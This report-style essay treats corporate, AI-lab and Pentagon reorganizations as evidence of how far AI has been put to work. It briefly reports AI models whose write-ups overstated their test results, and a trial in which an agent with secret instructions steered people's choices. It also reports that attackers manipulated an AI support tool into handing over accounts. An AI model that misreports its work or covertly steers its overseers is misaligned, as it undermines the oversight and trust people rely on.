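In May an outsider could see Meta's structure, hiring and budget all changing at once. Reuters had reported in March that Meta might lay off 20 percent or more of its staff, and in April that the first 10 percent would go on 20 May, with more cuts later in the year. Meta also scrapped plans to fill 6,000 open positions, according to *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026). It was planning at least $125 billion of capital spending for the year, and Yu and colleagues had given its latest annual report their top score for AI. An outsider would naturally have inferred that Meta's agents could already do much of its employees' work and that another round of layoffs would follow in the fall. Zuckerberg had dropped the second round before the first took effect, but outsiders did not learn this for 99 days.

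The missing layers of management were weak evidence of integration even then, since companies flatten their hierarchies with or without AI. In March, Fortune (2026) quoted the organizational scholar André Spicer, who said that flat structures go in and out of fashion and tend to be popular when the economy is good. He said that removing layers saves money at first but later causes problems such as burned-out managers. Meta itself had pushed managers to take non-managerial jobs or leave in 2023, before it had AI agents to replace anyone.

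By June outsiders could learn what the new AI roles involved. The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026) reports that Meta sent roughly 6,500 people to its new Applied AI unit. They wrote coding puzzles and other problems that Meta's models could not yet solve. This was strong evidence that Meta's agents could not yet replace its engineers. If they could, Meta would hardly have needed thousands of engineers to train them.

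The same article reports that Meta then let these employees choose whether to stay. Meta did this mainly because morale was low, so it is weak evidence about the technology. Tech Brew's *Meta's move-fast-and-break-morale era* adds that Meta proposed a limit of about 20 direct reports per manager, down from 50. This is stronger evidence, because Meta was conceding that so few managers could not do the job.

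In July Zuckerberg told employees that progress on agents "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", according to Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*. The admission is strong evidence because a chief executive who is spending more than $100 billion a year on AI has every reason to give the opposite impression. Together with the August report on code and features, it should have moved a forecaster from believing that Meta had integrated AI agents into its work to believing that it had expected to but had not yet managed it.

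The September request for managers adds little. It was voluntary and concerned only the Applied AI division.

Anyone who relied on official headcount would have been confused for longer. Meta reported 77,986 employees at the end of March in its first-quarter results (Meta, 2026) and 75,472 at the end of June in its second-quarter results (Meta, 2026), a fall of 3 percent. But the June figure still included about 8,000 people who had lost their jobs in May. Without them, the fall was more than 13 percent.

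A premature reorganization isn't necessarily wrong. Zuckerberg predicted in July that agents would improve within three to six months, and parts of Meta still use small AI-assisted teams. If the agents become good enough in 2027, Project OT will look about a year early. The British army's mechanized force preceded the change it signaled by much more than that. In May 2026, Meta's reorganization was good evidence of what its leaders expected from AI, but not of what AI could do.

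### Klarna and Block

Most of the AI reorganization at Klarna, a Swedish payments company, has lasted, although the company became a standard example of a failed one. In February 2024 Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

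Although many news reports treated the rehiring as a full reversal, Klarna said in November 2025 that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the rehiring. It also said that its staff had fallen from 5,527 to 2,907 since 2022, mostly because it had not replaced people who left, while revenue had more than doubled. These are Klarna's own figures, published two months after it listed its shares in New York. Klarna also had other reasons to shrink, and had begun laying people off in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Still, the assistant had kept its role for well over a year, and the rehiring corrected the balance between software and people.

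Klarna's software was already answering most chats when the company described the savings, whereas Meta planned its cuts around agents that were still unproven. Customer service also divides into separate conversations, so the assistant can pass a difficult one to a person without disrupting the rest. An engineering team that loses the only person who understands an old system has no such fallback. Klaric reports that some Meta teams lost 30 to 40 percent of their members and struggled to keep up, and that others lost engineers with critical knowledge to the training unit.

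Block, the American company behind Square and Cash App, made a deeper cut than Meta. In February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, reduced the workforce from more than 10,000 people to just under 6,000, saying that AI tools allowed much smaller teams. In October Block's finance and operations chief, Amrita Ahuja, predicted that companies' organization charts would soon list AI agents alongside human teams. *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports her remarks and mentions no retreat from the cuts. But the article gives no later figures for headcount, output or rehiring, so it can't show that the smaller company works as well as the old one.

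Block also had unusual room to cut. It had about 3,800 employees at the end of 2019 and more than three times as many four years later, so even after the layoffs it was larger than before the pandemic. When it cut 931 jobs in March 2025, Dorsey told employees the aim was not to replace them with AI. AI tools improved a great deal over the following year, which may explain why he gave a different reason in 2026. But undoing years of rapid hiring would also explain much of the cut. Block is therefore a candidate for a lasting reorganization, though the evidence so far is weaker than for Klarna.

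### Layoffs attributed to AI

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so even if all the layoffs in Goldman's count were in the United States, they would make up about 0.3 percent of the total.

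The count also depends on the reasons companies choose to give. Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 in a message that called AI the most transformative technology since the internet. Days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", and blamed too many layers of management. Anyone who relied on the first statement would have wrongly classified the layoffs as AI-driven.

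Companies seem less willing to attribute layoffs to AI on official forms than in statements to investors. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers who file notice of a mass layoff whether automation was a reason. Bloomberg reported that by early 2026 about 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box. Some may have feared attention from politicians or unions, so automation probably did contribute to some of the layoffs. But when a company credits AI in front of investors and leaves it off a government form, forecasters have good reason to doubt what it told investors.

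Many of the layoffs that companies sincerely attribute to AI are based on what they expect it to do. In a December 2025 survey of about 1,000 executives for *Harvard Business Review*, Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan found that 21 percent of organizations had made large cuts in anticipation of what AI would do, and only 2 percent because of AI they had put to use. If Goldman's 208,000 layoffs divide similarly, the total reflects executives' expectations more than integration. That survey is a year old, and the balance may have shifted as agents improved. The Census finding that job cuts went together with operational changes suggests that some attributions are accurate.

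AI can also lead to layoffs without doing the work of the people laid off, because companies may cut staff to fund it. Tronco says Meta's May layoffs were partly intended to free up resources for AI development. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta now expects to invest $135–145 billion in 2026. If each of the 8,000 employees cost Meta $400,000 a year, the layoffs would save $3.2 billion a year, or about 2 percent of that investment. So they could not have paid for much of the AI. They could still have mattered to investors, since Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was $784 million in the second quarter and minus $2.1 billion in the third.

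A forecaster should therefore record the cause of a layoff separately from its size. Only cuts that follow AI taking over the work are direct evidence of integration. Cuts that pay for data centers show how much a company is willing to invest in AI, but the company might make them even if none of its own employees used AI.

### Five questions for a reorganization

These cases suggest five questions to ask about any reorganization. The answers for Meta run to the fall of 2026:

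| Question | Meta |
|---|---|
| Did recurring money move? | Yes, but mainly toward building AI |
| Did decision rights move? | Partly: pod leaders run daily work, but people still decide ratings and promotions |
| Did the organization remove the old way of working? | Partly: about 8,000 people left and at least 11 units use pods, but some staff could return to their old teams |
| Did output change? | Somewhat: 36 percent more changes reached users, but with 40 percent more major incidents |
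| Did the structure survive a year? | Unknown until May 2027 |

On the first question, spending can overstate how far a company has integrated AI. Meta's capital spending reached $34.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier, and its research and development costs had risen 67 percent in the second quarter. But Meta builds AI models and uses AI to sell advertising, so it would need much of this spending even if its employees worked exactly as before. A better sign of integration would be a product team paying for agents with money it used to spend on salaries.

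Decision rights at Meta moved mostly from one group of people to another. One exception was an AI customer support tool that had the authority to change the email address on an Instagram account. In June hackers took over prominent accounts, including a dormant one from the Obama White House, just by asking the tool to change their email addresses. Handing a decision to software is strong evidence that a company depends on AI, but the takeovers are evidence that Meta did so too early.

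Removing the old way of working has a similar limitation as evidence. It shows that going back would be expensive, but a company can come to depend on an arrangement that works badly, so the list also includes output. Revenue is a poor measure of output here. Meta's revenue was growing 33 percent a year in the first quarter, before the layoffs, and 26 percent in the third, but neither the growth nor the slowdown is good evidence of the reorganization's effect. Features shipped, incidents and the time needed to fix them are much more directly related to the work that changed.

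Judging by these answers, Meta's reorganization was real but premature, and it included some ordinary cost cutting. A forecaster who asked only about money and departures would have rated it far too highly.

Lasting a year is only a minimum test of a reorganization. The Army's pentomic divisions lasted several years and were still a false alarm. Waiting a year also reduces lead time. That is acceptable if the gains take five to seven years, as they did with computers, but a year could be most of the warning if companies adapt to AI much faster. A forecaster can ask about money, decision rights and the old way of working as soon as a company reorganizes, and treat the result as provisional until there is evidence on output.

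The questions come from a few cases whose results were already partly known, so they need to be tested on cases that are still open. Block's reorganization can be tested in February 2027, a year after its layoffs. It will pass if the company still has about 6,000 employees, its gross profit has kept growing, and it has not replaced the people it laid off with contractors. Meta's reorganization has not yet been tested this way.

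## Reading organizational change inside AI labs

AI labs build the models and use the strongest ones internally, often before release. They can therefore redesign their work sooner than Travelers and Klarna, which had to wait for another company to build a model that could do the work. If organizations are going to reorganize around AI, labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic should be among the first.

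Usage data support this. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, compares the use of Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating work to AI agents, inside and outside the company. Nearly everyone at OpenAI used it, while use elsewhere was lower and more uneven but growing fast. In June 2026 the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output as in November 2025. OpenAI employs or pays everyone who wrote the study. Its staff also have unusual reasons to use its products, so a hospital or a bank will probably adopt such tools more slowly.

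Reorganization at a lab could also change the technology itself. A lab that hands research to AI may get better AI, which can then do more of the research, whereas an insurer may get a cheaper claims department. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this could lead to an AI system that designs and develops its own successor, and acknowledges that the company hasn't reached that point yet.

Researchers disagree about how strong this feedback is. Anthropic estimated that its overall progress would double only if AI raised productivity by roughly ten times as much as it had so far. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, interprets this as about a fortyfold speedup of human work and guesses that a fivefold speedup would be enough.

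From August to October 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, studied this question inside Anthropic. According to Globaia's summary, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80 percent of the speedup. METR's findings fit Redwood's guess better than Anthropic's estimate, but well-specified tasks are only part of overall progress.

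Outsiders can't check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have only what labs publish and what they can't hide.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed fourteen metrics for AI research automation, the use of AI to do the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. Four of the metrics concern the organization: researcher headcount, the distribution of computing power, the capital share of research spending, and the list of actions that AI may take without approval.

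### Headcount and the gap between researchers

The headcount metric counts a lab's AI researchers by team and seniority. It excludes staff in areas such as marketing and law, and people who build products on existing models. Chan and colleagues would also track how much researchers' performance varies, using rough measures such as salaries, code contributions and computing budgets.

If a lab's headcount fell while its models kept improving, a few people with AI were probably doing work that used to need many. A widening performance gap between researchers would suggest that AI greatly helps those who use it well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, shows a wide gap in how much AI researchers use. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.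 *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), published in November, reports bills of up to $23,000 a day.

But high spending may not mean high performance. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who manage projects, so some of the gap may reflect different jobs. Performance is hard to measure because a researcher can go a long time without results before a breakthrough. Headcount is easier to measure, but funding, the job market and changes of strategy also affect it.

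Headcount is the easiest of the four metrics to follow because outsiders can estimate it from LinkedIn profiles, but they can't see how performance varies within a team.

### Where the computing power goes

A lab divides its computing power among training new models, testing them, running experiments, serving customers and running AI for its own staff. This last use, called internal inference, includes the agents that write code and carry out research. If internal inference grows faster than the computing power that serves customers, the lab is probably automating more of its research. The comparison matters because a growing lab will use more computing power for everything.

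The distribution can also change for reasons unrelated to automation. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, fell by 59 percent for Astra-class models. Other models took up about 85 percent of what Astra lost, so the total fell by only about 2 percent. Someone who saw only the Astra figure would have thought that research had fallen sharply.

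Labs can also shift computing power toward customers because investors want revenue, or need less computing power for a task because they have found a more efficient method. They don't all sort their work into the same categories, which makes labs hard to compare.

This metric is probably the hardest for outsiders to see. In 2024, many labs stopped disclosing how much computing power they used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and estimates based on spending lack the necessary detail. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of computing power as one of its three measurements, and the company plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety lab Apollo Research,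 that the first attempt at such monitoring, an assessment by METR, lost a planned check of the computing power devoted to safety partway through.

### The capital share of research spending

Chan and colleagues define the capital share as the percentage of a lab's research and development (R&D) spending that goes to compute, meaning computing power:

capital share = (compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending) × 100

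As AI takes over work from researchers, a lab should spend more on compute relative to salaries, which should raise compute's share of its total spending.

Suppose a lab spends $10 billion on R&D in one year, including $6 billion on compute. The next year it spends $20 billion, including $14 billion on compute. Its capital share has risen from 60 to 70 percent, but the extra $8 billion of compute could have paid for very different things:

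| | First year | Second year, if the lab bought bigger training runs | Second year, if it bought more agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs and experiments | $5.5 billion | $13 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Internal agents | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Staff and other costs | $4 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Capital share | 60% | 70% | 70% |

If the lab bought bigger training runs, agents still account for 5 percent of its R&D spending. If it bought agents, it now spends more on them than on its staff and all other costs together. The capital share is 70 percent either way, so a forecaster also needs to know how the lab divides its compute. Staff and other costs rose by half in both cases, so a rising capital share doesn't mean the lab is shrinking its workforce.

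Prices can distort the share too. If the price of compute had halved in the second year, the lab would have paid $7 billion for the same computing power and spent $13 billion in total. The capital share would have fallen to 54 percent even if agents were doing far more of the research than before.

Any lab could easily calculate its capital share, since it already tracks these costs for budgets and taxes. Outsiders usually can't, because a listed company has to publish its total R&D spending but not how much of it went to internal agents. Chan and colleagues suggest that labs report their capital share and distribution of compute to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Confidential reports would help officials more than public forecasters.

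### What AI may do without approval

A permission list sets out which actions a lab's AI systems may take and how much human review each action needs. These might include changing a live product's code, starting a training run, releasing a model or opening sensitive data. Of the metrics here, this one is closest to decision rights, which were among the better signs at ordinary companies. A lab that lets agents start large training runs without approval is trusting their judgment about spending a lot of money.

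Formal permissions may differ from what happens in practice. Managers may grant exceptions freely, or approve whatever an agent proposes. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people whose AI agent had secret instructions to favor one option chose that option 86 percent of the time. A lab could therefore require human approval for everything and still leave most choices to its agents.

A detailed list of agents' permissions would help attackers and rivals, so labs are unlikely to publish one. They could more safely publish a summary, such as whether agents may change any of the company's code. For now, people appear to hold the most important permissions. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

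### Why headcount may rise until the last bottleneck

Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics lag, because they measure automation that has already happened. By the time the metrics look worrying, it may be too late to do much. METR (2026) made a similar point in July about measuring acceleration from the abilities of finished models, which nobody can observe until the models exist.

A lab's permission list may lag what its agents can do by months. This delay is a bigger problem for a regulator who wants to intervene than for someone forecasting the economy, because the list may still change well before banks and hospitals make the same change. But if automated research makes AI progress much faster, that lead could shrink just when a forecaster needs it.

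They also warn about bottlenecks. A lab could automate almost all of its research and still depend on people for one task, such as choosing the overall direction. The metrics would then show extensive automation even if research had sped up little. Automating that last task could speed up research dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Writing code and running experiments take 60 of them, and choosing what to try and checking the results take the other 40. If agents do the coding and experiments ten times as fast, the project takes 46 days. Making those agents another ten times faster would save only about five more days, so the lab would do better to hire people who are good at choosing and checking. If AI also made the choosing and checking ten times as fast, the project would take 10 days.

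Anthropic already seems to be in something like the first stage. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude produced more code. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic also found Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for a person.

Rising headcount at a lab is not evidence against automation. People become more valuable while progress is limited by work that AI cannot yet do, and a lab may keep hiring them until AI can do that work too. The largest acceleration might already have begun by the time headcount fell. A change in what a lab hires people to do, from writing code to choosing and checking research, would probably be an earlier sign.

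### Three figures for agents at work

The labs' own reports contain three figures that people often quote as measures of AI research automation:

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 26 percent (Anthropic, August 2026) | Share of research and engineering work that Claude leads | How much that work contributes to better models |
| About 30,000 agents (Anthropic, August 2026) | Agents doing research and engineering at any one time | How many people work with them and what the agents achieve |
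| 5.7 agent workdays (OpenAI, November 2026) | Agents' running time, in eight-hour days, for each workday of human labor | What the agents achieve |

Pistillo and colleagues trace the first two to Anthropic's report on its measurements. The third comes from OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), which has the same main title as the September report.

The share of work that Claude "leads" rose to 26 percent from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a broad request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result. It is the second-highest of six levels, and Anthropic did not find Claude fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured. Pistillo and colleagues take the rise to mean that labs are increasingly handing over decisions about safety and deployment. That doesn't follow from the definition, and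 they acknowledge later in their report that people still make those decisions.

OpenAI's figure of 5.7 agent workdays for each human workday equals about 46 hours of running time, or roughly two agents working around the clock. Converting Anthropic's 30,000 agents to the same unit would require knowing how many people work alongside them and how many hours the agents run. If Anthropic had a hypothetical research staff of 3,000 and the agents ran day and night, the figure would be 30 agent workdays for each human workday, about five times OpenAI's. If the agents spent 80 percent of that time waiting for a person, and only active time counted, the figure would drop to 6, almost the same as OpenAI's. Neither figure can be converted into a share of work that AI leads.

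Changes within one series are more informative. At OpenAI, agents ran for less time than people worked until June 2026. The ratio of agent running time to human working time then rose to 3.1 in mid-August and 5.7 by November. Some of that running time produces nothing useful, however. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of multi-hour research tasks without human help but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks related to inference.

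A much smaller change may be better evidence of integration: researchers are asking their colleagues for help less often. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them. OpenAI also found fewer requests in one of its main internal technical support channels, and it knows of no other human-run channel that has taken them over. The researchers are probably getting help from agents instead, and it is hard to see why they would do this for show.

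The labs have mixed motives when they publish such figures. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell agents, so high numbers are good advertising, but Chan and colleagues point out that labs might understate automation if they feared government intervention. Without outside checks, a forecaster can't assume the bias runs in one direction.

### Rule changes as signs

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making models more powerful. The rule suggests that Anthropic's researchers would otherwise start using each model very soon, and that Amodei expects this to matter, since a lab would have little reason to make such a rule if new models were useless for research.

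The rule may not slow Anthropic much, though, because its researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If a new model would make their research 10 percent faster, they lose 1.4 days of progress at the old pace by waiting 14 days, and they lose the full 14 days if it would double their speed. Amodei also wants other labs to slow down, so he may have adopted the rule partly to set an example. Reuters reports that six companies have agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams. The rule is still better evidence about Anthropic's research than those teams are, because the government's request did not depend on how each lab uses its agents.

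Whether Anthropic keeps the rule will be more informative than the announcement. Anthropic would lose a lot by keeping it for a model that is far better than the last one while a competitor is catching up. If Anthropic drops the rule at that point, the most likely reason is that two weeks of research with the new model have become too valuable to give up. Dropping the rule could therefore be stronger evidence of AI research automation than adopting it was.

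Anthropic may soon make other rules of this kind. Pistillo and colleagues cite its November filing for a stock market listing, in which the company disclosed that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Anthropic is also considering whether to require human approval for certain decisions, but hasn't specified which. Companies list many possible risks in such filings, so the disclosure alone is weak evidence. A published list of reserved decisions would be much better evidence, because forecasters could see when Anthropic removed something from it.

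### Epoch AI's test of invention

All these signs concern how much labs use AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested something closer to what would accelerate AI progress. It asked models to invent a training method as good as one people had recently developed, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Their write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so they were not really inventing it.

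This is compatible with Claude leading a quarter of Anthropic's research and engineering work. A task that Claude leads still begins with a person's request, after somebody has decided it is worth doing. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' output. According to Globaia's summary, METR likewise concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

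One test doesn't show how inventive the labs' agents are. Epoch's budget of a few thousand dollars is less than some OpenAI researchers spend on agents in a day, and labs have stronger models than those Epoch tested. AI can make major discoveries in mathematics when enough agents work together. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. But a computer can check a proof, whereas a lab has to run costly experiments to learn whether a training method works. METR calculated in November that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster this year, which suggests that OpenAI is using better methods but doesn't show whether people or agents thought of them.

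The labs therefore seem to use AI much more for carrying out research than for choosing what to research. The next signs of change would be a rise in the share of agents' output that goes to planning, or permission for agents to start large training runs. If models pass a test like Epoch's before either change, reorganization will have followed capability even inside the labs. If a lab grants those permissions while its models still fail such tests, it may be repeating Meta's mistake of reorganizing around agents that weren't ready.

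## Reading budgets, offices and doctrine in governments

AI labs can keep their most revealing figures private, but a democratic government usually has to ask its legislature for money in public. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for up to $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a small office that develops and buys drones. That was about 240 times the $225.9 million the group had received for fiscal 2026. By early December Congress still had not passed a full-year defense budget, and the bills moving through its committees left out nearly all of the money. The request alone was therefore weak evidence that the US military was about to rebuild itself around autonomous weapons.

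### From request to contract, and from speech to exercise

Money, offices and ideas each go through several steps in a government, and each step is evidence of something different. The budget steps below have American names, but most democracies have similar steps.

| | Step | What it adds as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Request: the president asks Congress for funds | Leaders want the change, or want to open a negotiation |
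| | Authorization: Congress permits a program and sets its rules | Politicians outside the organization agree, but no money moves |
| | Appropriation: Congress gives legal authority to spend | The program has beaten others that wanted the same money |
| | Obligation: the agency signs contracts | Suppliers are about to build something |
| Offices | Announcement | Leaders have made a promise in public |
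| | Staff | People have left other jobs to work there |
| | Legal authority over budgets, purchases or careers | Other offices have given up some of their power |
| Ideas | Strategy | Leaders have described what they want |
| | Doctrine | The force has decided how it will fight |
| | Training and exercises | Units are practicing it, and its faults become visible |

The later steps are better evidence because more people have to agree to them, including some who lose by agreeing, but waiting for them reduces the lead time.

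It also matters whether the money will recur. Congress renews the base budget every year, so an office funded through it can hire permanent staff and plan purchases several years ahead. One-time money is less dependable and slower to take effect. In July 2025 Congress gave the Pentagon around $152 billion in one-time money. Almost a year later the Pentagon had obligated only half of these funds, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. When Congress is late with a budget, it passes a stopgap bill that extends the base budget but not the one-time programs.

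### Replicator

Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, announced the Replicator project in August 2023. She promised that the military would field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, mainly to offset China's advantage in numbers. Replicator had a powerful sponsor, a clear target and about $500 million for its first year. By the deadline in August 2025, it had delivered only hundreds of systems.

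Replicator never had a permanent office of its own or consistent funding. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, ran it alongside other work, and some of the first year's money came out of other programs. Hicks left office in January 2025. Late that year the Pentagon dissolved Replicator and gave its work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Trimble, in *Debrief*, called the group little known even after the $54.6 billion request.

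Anyone checking the table in 2024 would have found that Replicator had an announcement and some money, but no office with lasting authority and no secure place in the base budget. That was a good reason to doubt the deadline, but not to doubt that the military would buy drones in large numbers, since the request for Replicator's successor soon far exceeded anything Replicator had. Like Britain's mechanized force of 1927, Replicator was a better sign of how warfare would change than of what the organization itself would achieve.

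### What Congress has done with the request

The Pentagon requested $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027. According to DefenseScoop, it sought $1.15 trillion through the annual budget process and $350 billion through reconciliation, a separate budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Nearly all the money for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group was in the reconciliation request.

By August, three of the four congressional defense committees had released their bills. The bills followed the regular request closely and did not address the $350 billion, according to Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 Spending Plans* (2026). The group's $54.6 billion was the largest item on Forecast International's list of what the Pentagon would lose without reconciliation.

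The chance of passing a reconciliation bill then shrank. In November, House Republicans told Axios that the Senate's plan had no chance of passing unless it came with spending cuts (Santaliz, 2026, *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*). Democrats take control of the House in January, so Republicans have only a few weeks left to pass such a bill without Democratic votes.

The Senate's appropriators have offered a much smaller sum on better terms. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its draft bill, lists an additional $3 billion for the group's work, paid from the annual budget. (The committee's staff got the group's name wrong, calling it a "Working Group".) These are the main possibilities:

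| Outcome | Money for the group's work | Compared with fiscal 2026 | Likely to recur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopgap for the whole year | About $0.2 billion | About the same | Yes, but with no growth |
| Senate committee's bill | At least $3 billion | At least 13 times as much | Yes |
| Full request | Up to $54.6 billion | About 240 times as much | Mostly not |

The $3 billion would be better evidence of a lasting reorganization than the $54.6 billion, although it is about 5 percent as large. The committee explicitly wants to build drone programs into the base budget, whereas Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has described the reconciliation money as a one-time investment. The committee also spread the $3 billion across the military services. This may weaken the group, which might not control the money. But the services run most of the military's training and purchasing, and a drone program funded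 from their own budgets should be harder to dissolve than Replicator was.

Congress has not settled any of this. On 3 December, Senate leaders were preparing a bill that would combine another stopgap funding measure with the annual defense policy act, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). Government funding runs out on 11 December, and the two parties had not agreed on a full-year defense budget.

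In October Hegseth asked for roughly $50 billion in reconciliation funds for autonomous and robotic systems, which is probably mostly the same money as the $53.6 billion for drones in the fiscal 2027 request. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) treats the two sums as separate, which would bring the total above $100 billion. But if the $53.6 billion had been in the regular request, the committees that followed that request would have included it, and Forecast International would not have listed the group among the biggest losers.

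If Congress refused the funding, that would limit how much the military could reorganize in 2027. But it would be weak evidence of whether drones work, because House Republicans object to adding to the national debt, and part of the dispute over military funding concerns the president's freedom to attack Iran.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The plans for a new headquarters have advanced further than the money. Hegseth first proposed a "sub-unified" command for autonomous warfare, which would sit inside an existing command, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense policy bill that would permit a full combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, led by a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*).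 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Replicator had no such support from a congressional committee before its launch.

On 30 November the two officials in charge of creating the command, Owen West and Max Strasiser, sent senior Pentagon leaders a one-page memo with deadlines. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists them:

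- By 4 December 2026, direct the services on career fields and ratings (the Navy's term for enlisted specialties) for robotics.
- By 31 December, confer with Congress about powers to buy equipment and to act somewhat like a separate military service.
- By 7 January 2027, send the president a nominee for commander.
- By 1 October 2027, reach "initial operational capability".

The career fields deserve the most attention, because new paths to senior command distinguished successful reorganizations from failed ones when militaries adopted earlier weapons. If a robotics specialist can become a senior sergeant but an officer in the same field can't command a brigade or a ship, the specialty will be roughly where naval aviation was before the act of 1926. Promotion lists over the next several years will show whether officers in the field can reach senior command.

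The October deadline is less useful to forecasters because the Pentagon decides for itself whether the deadline has been met. Outsiders could instead check whether the command has its own budget and can buy equipment without asking the services. US Special Operations Command got both when Congress created it in the 1980s and has kept them since.

A new combatant command of this kind needs authorization from Congress. If Congress doesn't grant it, West and Strasiser wrote, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". A command that rests on delegated powers could start work on time, but a later secretary could abolish it with another memo. The staffing is also partly temporary, since West is on leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit. The final text of the defense policy act will therefore be much stronger evidence than the announcement.

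The services are reorganizing too. Scanlon (2026) reports in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* that an Army memo dated the day after Hegseth's speech ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each of the other services will also form a component of the new Autonomous Warfare Command. These changes all follow from Hegseth's decision, so a forecaster who treated them as independent signs would be overcounting.

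Doctrine and training seem to lag behind budgets and offices. In July 2025 Hegseth told the services to treat small drones as expendable, like ammunition, and to include mock drone battles in training. He also let colonels and Navy captains buy small drones, which moved purchasing decisions down the hierarchy. More than a year later, the Senate Appropriations Committee still complained of the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields" to training and doctrine. The committee wanted more money for defense, so it had a reason to stress problems, but training is also where new weapons have usually met the most resistance.

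### How much of the drone money is for AI?

A drone doesn't have to contain much AI. Many attack drones have a pilot who watches a video feed and steers by radio or through a long fiber-optic cable. An army could buy a million of these and change warfare without depending on AI at all. Oliverio's breakdown of the $53.6 billion request shows how far apart the two can be:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars | Share |
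|---|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 | 32% |
| Defending against drones | 14.4 | 27% |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | 8% |
| Institutions and personnel | 4.3 | 8% |

Only the 8 percent for collaborative autonomy (software that lets drones work together) is clearly for AI. The AI share is probably higher, because some of the drones and defensive systems will have AI built in. But these categories don't show whether it is 10 percent or 50 percent, so a forecaster should not count the full $53.6 billion as military spending on AI.

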